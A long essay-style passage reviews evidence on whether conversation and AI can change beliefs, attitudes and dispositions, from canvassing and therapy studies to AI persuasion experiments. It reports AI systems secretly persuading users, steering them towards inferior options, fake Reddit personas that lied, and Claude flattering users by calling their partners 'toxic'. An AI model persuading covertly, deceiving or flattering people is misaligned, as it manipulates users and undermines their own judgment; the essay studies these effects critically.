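Prejudice is more like the dispositions that AI might argue people out of than diet is. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested a campaign in Miami in which canvassers visited voters unannounced and talked with them for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with the experience of transgender people. Voters in the comparison group talked about recycling instead.

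The 501 voters who came to the door then received surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. On a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100, those who had talked about prejudice rated transgender people about 10 points higher than the others did. The difference lasted for at least three months. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. An advertisement attacking laws against discrimination lowered support for such a law in both groups, but the voters who had talked about prejudice remained more supportive. However, everyone in the study had already agreed to answer surveys, and the researchers did not observe how anyone treated a transgender person.

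In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) then tested which part of the conversation mattered. Across three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers gave only arguments, which had no detectable effect on attitudes. Others had the same conversation but also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging. That version reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. In the other two experiments, on transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04. These changes are small and, again, were measured only by survey answers.

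The result counts against the hope that better arguments will be enough, because stories persuade people differently. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that immigrants still compete for jobs. It is much harder to reply to a canvasser's account of a friend who fears deportation. Kalla and Broockman chose stories partly for this reason. They cite research showing that people argue back less against stories, find them less manipulative, and become less critical when absorbed in them. Listening without judgment helps by making it less embarrassing to admit a mistake. Neither method depends on whether the conclusion is true, so a canvasser with a moving story about a crime committed by an immigrant might use both to make voters more hostile to immigrants.

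Stories can still give people reasons. Someone who has never thought about living in fear of deportation learns something relevant from hearing what it is like. A voter who remembers being judged unfairly, and then sees that transgender people face the same thing, is reasoning by analogy, much as Persson and Savulescu say that reason extends sympathy from one group to another. But the analogy may not be what reduces prejudice. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separated three kinds of storytelling and found the best support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter simply hears about the experiences of someone in the other group.

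Arguments do change some minds without a doorstep visit, at least among people who ask for them. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post opinions and credit anyone who changes them. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, used a language model to identify the values each side expressed. When the two sides' values were one standard deviation further apart over the whole conversation, the odds of changing the poster's mind were about a third lower. This is only a correlation, and people may start to talk like the person persuading them as they change their minds. But it fits the idea that arguments work best when they connect a new opinion to a value someone already holds. If so, arguments would change attitudes, the second of the five levels of change, and leave values and dispositions mostly unchanged.

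### Therapy, coaching and personality

Larger changes have come from programmes that last for weeks or months. Psychologists usually measure broad personality dispositions, such as emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness, by asking people to rate statements about themselves. In 2017 Brent Roberts and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 207 studies that measured such traits before and after an intervention, usually therapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations, about five times the average effect in the meat studies. Emotional stability improved most, followed by extraversion. The changes also appeared in controlled experiments and persisted after treatment ended.

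Most of these people were patients who wanted to feel better, so they are a poor guide to people who are happy with their prejudices. Emotional stability is also very different from fairness to outsiders. The type of therapy made little difference to how much people changed. Cognitive therapy is the type most like argument, since the therapist asks patients to test their beliefs against the evidence. If reasoning were the main cause of the change, cognitive therapy should have changed people clearly more than the other types did.

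In a 2021 trial by Mirjam Stieger and colleagues, 1,523 adults, not necessarily patients, each chose a trait they wanted to change and used a coaching app for three months. A simple chatbot in the app set them tasks and prompted them to reflect on their progress. By the end, those who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and those who wanted less of one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases, which they put at 0.35, but they did not reliably notice the decreases. The changes were still there three months later. But the trial compared app users with people on a waiting list for only the first month, so the later figures have no control group.

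Newer AI systems can hold a much more natural conversation than that app could. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use Therabot, a chatbot built on generative AI, for four weeks or to wait. Among users with symptoms of depression, those symptoms fell by about half on average, more than in the waiting group. AI could therefore plausibly do some of the work of a therapist. But the trial followed people for only eight weeks and measured symptoms, which can improve without any change in personality.

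Even in a trial that measured personality, a changed score might not mean a changed disposition. Suppose a man is coached for three months to become more organised, and then agrees more strongly than before with the statement "I keep my things tidy". He may have become tidier, but he may also want to believe that his effort was worthwhile, be in a better mood, or have learned what an organised person would answer. His standards may also have dropped, so that a desk he would once have called a mess now seems tidy to him. His wife's rating would be better evidence, though she may be looking for improvement if she knows about the coaching. Inspecting his desk unannounced a year later would be better still.

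The cafeteria receipts avoid these problems because the students did not know that anyone was checking. But the meat studies record conduct in only one kind of situation, and a disposition should show itself across many. A student who buys less chicken on campus may eat just as much of it at home, or may have formed a new lunch habit without caring any more about animals. The personality studies cover a wide range of situations but rely on what people say about themselves. To show that an AI had made employers less partial, researchers would need to follow their hiring, and preferably their other decisions about relatives and strangers, for years after the conversations stopped.

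### What argument did to slavery

History covers much longer periods than any experiment, but it has no control group. The abolition of slavery is the obvious example. Many societies accepted slavery for most of recorded history, and now almost nobody openly defends it. If moral argument caused this change, then argument can change whole societies permanently.

The British campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that argument can change lasting dispositions. In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker committee in London began to publish evidence about the trade and organise petitions. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed one. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that economic interest explained the timing, because the Caribbean colonies were losing their value to Britain. Seymour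 Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. Later research by Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years, which economic interest alone can hardly explain.

But the people who signed the petitions were mostly not the people who owned slaves. Signing required little sacrifice, and the campaign only had to change their opinion of a distant practice. The owners, who would have had to change their way of life, mostly resisted until the law forced them, and Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by rebelling, most successfully in Haiti, and again in Jamaica shortly before the 1833 law. The campaigners also didn't have to give up favouring their own group. Kaufmann and Pape think that many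 of them mainly wanted to cleanse their own society of sin, and cared less about belonging to a moral community that included everyone.

The American Quakers are a better test, because Quakers who opposed slavery argued with slave owners directly. John Woolman, a tailor and preacher from New Jersey, spent years visiting Quaker slave owners and urging them to free their slaves. Some did. In 1758 the Quakers' governing meeting in Philadelphia began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it decided to expel those who would not free the slaves they had. So argument did persuade some people to act against their own interests. But even in a small religious community that took conscience very seriously, the change took decades, and the meeting resorted to expulsion for owners who were not persuaded.

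Elsewhere the law changed without anyone persuading the slave owners. Brazil suppressed its slave trade in 1850 after British warships had entered its harbours to seize slave ships. In the United States slavery ended after a civil war, and southern states soon passed laws that restricted where freed people could work and travel. The old attitudes long outlived slavery. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen found that white people in southern counties where slavery had been most common in 1860 still expressed more racial resentment than white people elsewhere in the South.

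Habit probably explains why nearly everyone now rejects slavery without having to be argued into it. A child who grows up where nobody owns slaves learns that owning them is unthinkable long before hearing any reason why. This suggests that a change could last, since each generation would not need the whole argument again. But children can absorb this judgment about slavery and still be as ready as their ancestors to divide people into "us" and "them".

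## How far do conversations with AI change beliefs and values?

When researchers pay people to discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, the participants' views shift by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, but most of that shift disappears within a year. When people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it argues with them only if the subject comes up, their views hardly move. To change human nature through argument, AI would have to persuade better than people do, and the changes would have to spread and last. The evidence that AI persuades better than people do is much stronger than the evidence that the changes spread and last.

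### From conspiracy theories to elections

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it. Belief fell by 20% and remained lower two months later, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought. Earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had been far less successful.

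*Just the Facts* (2026) tested why the AI persuaded people by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect shrank sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Telling the AI to be concise cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening the effect. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI could reason people out of their errors, because conspiracy theorists have a reputation for ignoring evidence.

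Two studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, applied the method to politics. In the *Nature* study, chatbots argued for one of the leading candidates in a national election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. Rand, who worked on both studies, pointed out that stated voting intentions are not the same as actual votes. According to Myers and Rosenbluth's *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, a short conversation was about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent American presidential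 elections.

A third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect in Britain remained after a month, though Rand told reporters it was around half. In the same study, a conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message from the same model. But Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which long conversations were no more persuasive than a single basic argument, so it is uncertain how much the back-and-forth adds.

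### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders, a harder test than comparing it with an advertisement. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

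The researchers looked for people who could persuade better than the AI. They ran a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to change minds online, and hired 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the third experiment they hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people's views relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

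| Persuaders | Shift in views (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were not detectably more persuasive.

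Restricting the AI worked better. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Normally, it replied within a second, at an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So the AI probably won by saying more in the time available, rather than through deeper insight into what moves people.

Some of the rules may have slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading. A friend, a family doctor or a canvasser talking to someone face to face might do much better against AI.

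In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, a difference of 14.7p. Linch objects that we can learn little about larger gifts from this result, since participants could lose at most £1. The objection is fair, and participants had also only just received the money. But the experiment did measure real donations, which most studies of AI persuasion don't.

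In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of whom had talked to their persuader about ten months earlier, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants donated.

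The small effect that remained after ten months is some evidence that people really changed their minds, because those who had only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer so much later. But six-sevenths of the effect had disappeared. An AI would have to keep talking to people to maintain the full change in their views, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or only restore what had faded.

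### Why do more facts persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI was more persuasive than humans because it gave more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, they detected no difference between human and AI persuaders.

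That is still a correlation between 13 averages, and the handicap made the AI's replies slower and shorter as well as reducing its claims. *Just the Facts* is better evidence because the researchers deliberately removed the facts, and persuasion fell. Shorter replies seemed to make the AI less persuasive in the handicap study but not in the conspiracy theory study. This is probably because the shorter replies about conspiracy theories still contained about 18 claims per conversation, down from 26, whereas the handicapped AI lost two-thirds of its claims.

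This is almost the opposite of what Kalla and Broockman found in door-to-door canvassing, where arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice but exchanging stories reduced it. In 71% of the human conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This was not a controlled comparison, because the persuaders chose their own approach. The difference between the two studies could also be due to their subject matter. Most people know little about any given policy proposal, so they can learn something new from a few facts, whereas someone who dislikes immigrants may have heard the statistics already. If that is right, AI's main advantage would be least useful against dispositions such as favouring one's own group.

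People who worry about AI persuasion usually imagine something more sinister than being given a lot of facts. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who considers fact-based persuasion good news for human reasonableness. He has a point, because people who change their minds in response to evidence are being reasonable.

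Conversations with AI seem to change beliefs whether or not the evidence the AI gives is true. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more falsehoods were barely more likely to feel that the AI had lied. In later work, Costello and colleagues found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

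Listeners probably could not have done better. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. Listeners could in principle have checked and rejected any claim, but they had to take most of them on trust. An AI that argued honestly at this speed would still be persuading, but its listeners could not tell it apart from one that was making things up.

People's trust in an AI has some effect on how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the AI was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%, so most of the effect remained even when people had a reason to be suspicious.

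### Five minutes on a moral question

Facts can correct a belief without changing anyone's moral standards. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change moral judgments directly. They showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and then talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

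For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. If someone had rated the manager above 5, it brought up excuses for him, such as the pressure he was under. If the rating was below 5, it dwelt on the harm. For the other four acts, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants rated each act again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated the acts once more two weeks later.

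The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The average rating of acts it excused fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 after two weeks. Among the 26 people who had also given some low ratings and completed the follow-up, the average rating of acts it condemned rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 after two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but neither the further fall nor the further rise in that period was statistically significant.

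A more serious problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Someone who hurriedly gives the manager an 8 may be judging him more harshly than usual, and will probably give a rating closer to their usual one next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can look exactly like persuasion.

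The paper's supplement partly answers this by comparing the acts the chatbot discussed with undiscussed acts that had similarly high or low first ratings. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved only for the discussed acts, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect.

The supplement compares the second ratings with the third, given two weeks later. High ratings of the undiscussed acts fell over that period, while ratings of the acts that the chatbot had excused stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But the undiscussed acts may have been catching up with the discussed ones, which might explain much of the two-week effect. A more useful analysis would compare the first rating with the third, for discussed and undiscussed acts that started at similar levels, but the supplement does not include one.

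The main measure of persuasion also can't separate the chatbot's influence from drift towards the middle of the scale. For the discussed acts, any movement in the chatbot's direction counted as positive, whether the rating rose or fell. For the undiscussed acts, a rise counted as positive and a fall as negative, so drift towards the middle from both ends would tend to cancel out. After two weeks the discussed acts scored 0.158 and the others 0.030, but drift alone could produce a gap of that kind. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random, so that it sometimes pushed an 8 towards 9, could have avoided the problem.

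Another limitation of *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) is that it compared the persuasive chatbot conversations with unrelated ones. People who spend five minutes thinking about why a manager promoted his relative may moderate a snap judgment even if nobody is pushing them. Measuring how much the pushing added would have required a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their evidence doesn't show this. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the one that chatted about cats as about equally likeable and convincing. However, people can find a salesman likeable and convincing while knowing that he is selling them something. The persuasive chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, so the attempt was covert, but the researchers needed to ask participants whether they had noticed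 it.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the results were inconsistent. The chatbot's overall effect on these ratings was small at first and had disappeared after two weeks. People wanted more punishment for acts the chatbot had condemned, but only at the two-week follow-up, and they did not want detectably less for acts it had excused. Teng and colleagues suggest that this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and because punishment is a separate kind of judgment. Both could be true, but if people had become more relaxed about nepotism in general, we might expect them to go easier on the manager without a separate conversation about his punishment.

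Lyu and colleagues also found that chatbots with moral principles shifted people's judgments for two weeks, so AI can plausibly have this effect. The Hong Kong experiment is good evidence that five minutes with a chatbot can change people's immediate moral ratings, but much weaker evidence that the change lasts.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these people had sat down for a conversation that the researchers wanted them to have. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

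Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. After the hidden persuasion, the typical person would favour the chatbot's side more than about 51% of people who had not had it. After the open conversation, that figure would be about 64%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21.

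So the persuasion researchers find in surveys is real. Kalla reproduced it in the same experiment that found almost no effect from eight weeks of ordinary use. It is still unclear why so little of that persuasion carried over to ordinary use.

### Attention, choice and dose

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an old distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. An argument can only persuade people who receive it, so its average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive it multiplied by its effect on them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies of AI persuasion use "enforced exposure", which sets that share at close to 100%.

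Real campaigns are much less effective. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. If every text went to a different voter, about 1.2% of them replied. Even if each conversation moved the voter by 13 points, the average shift among everyone texted would be only 0.15 points.

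The same arithmetic could explain Kalla's result. Suppose that one person in ten discussed the economic policy with the hidden persuader, and that each of them moved as far as people did in the open conversation. The group average would then be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. But the average would be much the same if everybody discussed the policy and hardly anyone was moved, so it can't show whether hidden persuasion is weak or is powerful but rarely has a chance to happen. Timing may also have mattered, because the open conversation came at the end, while any effect the hidden persuader had in the second week had six weeks to wear off.

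Whether people choose to have the conversation matters, as well as how much attention they pay. Survey participants have agreed to be there and are paid for it, but at home they can change the subject or close the window. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and suspects that volunteers do not hold their opinions very strongly. The label is fair, but the suspicion doesn't fit the evidence very well. The American election study moved people with strong party loyalties too, according to PsyPost. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to AI.

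Most people also have little exposure to AI on political topics. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask the question, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Many of them presumably did so only once or twice. The therapy and coaching that changed people's personality scores lasted weeks and had the patient's full cooperation, which is very different from an occasional remark about economic policy.

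Hidden persuasion by AI has worked well in experiments where people asked the AI for help with the same thing it was meant to influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one in which 233 people consulted an AI about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote an inferior option, and these raised the odds that people would prefer it by five to eight times. At least three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful.

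Professionals did no better. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports an experiment in which Anthropic asked 50 analysts to evaluate a farm advice programme using its coding agent, Claude Code. At each step, the agent argued for one of two reasonable methods, chosen by coin toss. It had to argue honestly and give way if the evidence went against it. Analysts switched methods in 60% of cases when the agent argued against their initial preference, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. About 77% used its arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

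Shopping may work the same way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book to keep, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. People who ask a chatbot which book to get are already giving it their attention, which political campaigns struggle to get.

None of these people had much invested in their first choice of fitness tracker or way of weighting farm data, so it makes sense that a persuasive adviser could change those preferences more than their politics. But many important decisions are like this too. If Marta asks an AI to compare her nephew with the other applicants, it will have her full attention on the very choice her favouritism affects. It might persuade her to hire a stranger without making her any less partial to her nephew.

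### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Tadepalli thinks AI's success at persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world at all. He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

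The advertisements are weak evidence because the experiments tested conversation, and an AI-made advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections. A four-point polling error has many possible causes and could easily hide a small effect in the other direction. The influence operations are better evidence about reach, but that report covered models that are now far out of date. Tadepalli's strongest evidence comes from text messages. One campaign told reporters that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

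Linch, writing for Forethought, is more cautious. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, despite the experiments in which it beat professionals, because its effects in the world seem too small for it to be any better. But Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, grabbing attention and even inventing ideologies. AI could be poor at those, which would limit its influence, and still be the best available at explaining why a belief is wrong.

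AI persuasion has succeeded outside a laboratory at least once. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. According to Linch, the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the tactics that the accounts used. Because some of those tactics were deceptive, the result is better evidence that AI can manipulate people than that it can reason with them. The result also fits the explanation from attention, because everyone who posts on that forum has asked for an argument.

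The political scientist Zhongren Chen and colleagues roughly estimated that, once a campaign has paid to reach voters, AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites these figures and argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. Newer models may cost even less to use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven recent ones beat standard campaign advertisements in surveys of 19,145 people, though a better model doesn't make voters more likely to open the message.

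The same bottleneck would probably limit any attempt to argue people out of favouring their own groups. Kalla observes that chatbots cannot force anyone into a conversation openly meant to persuade them, and people content with their loyalties have little reason to start one.

### Which of the five levels changed?

Conversations with AI most clearly change beliefs about facts. People who gave up a conspiracy theory or an economic misconception had usually heard evidence against it. Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for at least two months.

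The political experiments mostly changed attitudes. Participants became more favorable toward a candidate or a policy, and a small part of the change lasted for up to ten months. Kalla's effect of 0.034 standard deviations was also a change in attitude, as were the preferences for a fitness tracker or a method of analysis, although nobody checked whether those preferences lasted beyond the experiment.

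The change Teng and colleagues found is closer to a change in attitudes than to the change in values they describe. A change in values would show up across many situations. Someone who had changed their standard on nepotism, for example, should also judge a mayor differently for giving his brother a contract. But the participants only re-rated the same eight acts.

No experiment has shown a change in a disposition. The experiment on donations to Save the Children comes closest, because people acted on what they had heard and were later tested again in the same situation. The researchers could no longer detect an effect in that second test.

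These experiments changed adults' answers, but none could test inherited psychology or show how the adults' children would grow up.

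## Can AI change people without trying to persuade them?

An AI can influence people without being told to persuade them. Someone who asks it to summarise news of a strike, finish an email or offer comfort after a quarrel might end up with a slightly different view. People make such requests far more often than they debate economic policy with a chatbot, so even small effects could matter. The influence might come from a slant in the AI's answers, from flattery, from people copying the AI, or eventually from its effect on who has children.

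### Slanted summaries and suggestions

An AI that answers a factual question has to choose what to mention and how to describe it, and those choices can favour one side even if every sentence is true. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects readers. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read accounts by the AI model GPT-4o, which was told to write as a historian and teacher but was not told to take a side. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely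 liberal).

Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and the AI's readers 3.57, with higher scores being more liberal. The difference is 0.14 standard deviations, so the typical reader of the AI's version gave more liberal answers than about 56% of Wikipedia's readers. When the researchers told the model to write from a liberal viewpoint, the average rose to 3.67, about twice the increase over Wikipedia that the AI's version produced without that instruction. When they told it to write from a conservative viewpoint, the average fell to 3.36.

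Shu and colleagues describe the move from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance to one leaning somewhat liberal, which overstates a change of a tenth of a point. The result is also fragile, because the default summaries had no detectable effect when the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect within each group. The comparison also can't show which text was slanted, since Wikipedia's editors make choices of their own. And because participants gave their opinions straight after reading, nobody knows whether the difference lasted until the next day.

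Writing assistants seem to have a stronger effect. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. These people leaned more towards that answer, both in their posts and in a later survey.

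*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2026), used a similar method with 2,582 people. The assistant suggested completions for people's sentences on subjects such as the death penalty, standardised tests and whether felons should vote. Attitudes moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their views.

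Forewarning people made no detectable difference. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman told Scientific American, but "nothing helped". DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning, however, made ChatGPT somewhat less persuasive. This may be because a suspicious person can discount a chatbot's claims, while a suggested phrase becomes part of the user's own sentence and no longer looks like somebody else's claim.

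The researchers have a similar explanation. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, they think users in effect write the biased view themselves, and earlier psychological research shows that stating a view can lead people to adopt it. This fits the finding that the suggestions worked better than similar arguments shown as ordinary text. But it can't fully explain the effect, because Particle.news reports that attitudes also shifted among people who did not accept the suggestions. Perhaps seeing an opinion while forming their own is enough to influence people.

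The researchers in these experiments chose the assistant's slant, so the results show what a biased assistant could do, not how biased ordinary assistants are. Most emails also give an assistant little chance to influence anyone's view of the death penalty. We lack a study that follows people for months while they use a commercial writing assistant for their normal work, then measures their attitudes after they stop.

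AI might also affect opinion without changing any writer's mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help alters the way readers see a writer's opinions. Suppose an assistant makes residents' letters about a new mosque sound more certain than the residents are. Their neighbours would get a false idea of what local people think. If Schwitzgebel and colleagues are right that people mostly do what they think their peers do, that false idea could change how the neighbours behave.

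### Flattery and borrowed judgment

People also ask AI whether they were wrong to shout at a colleague, or whether their partner is selfish. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this was distorting users' values. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

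Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment distorted if it does not fit the values of the person making it. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. The person knows the facts and cares about the forest, but a conversation with an AI creates unconscious pressure to put economic needs first.

Researchers can rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. A conversation is rated none if the AI helps users clarify their own values, moderate if the user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically hands moral judgment over to it, for example by saying "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 70 has mild potential, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100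 severe. At 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues' illustrative figure, about 48,000 a day would be rated severe.

These rates are rough because another AI model assigned the ratings. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since "mild" counts as a match even when a human would have said "none".

In the conversations rated moderate or severe, users nearly always asked for a verdict themselves. In some, they asked repeatedly whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the users to leave. Users rarely pushed back.

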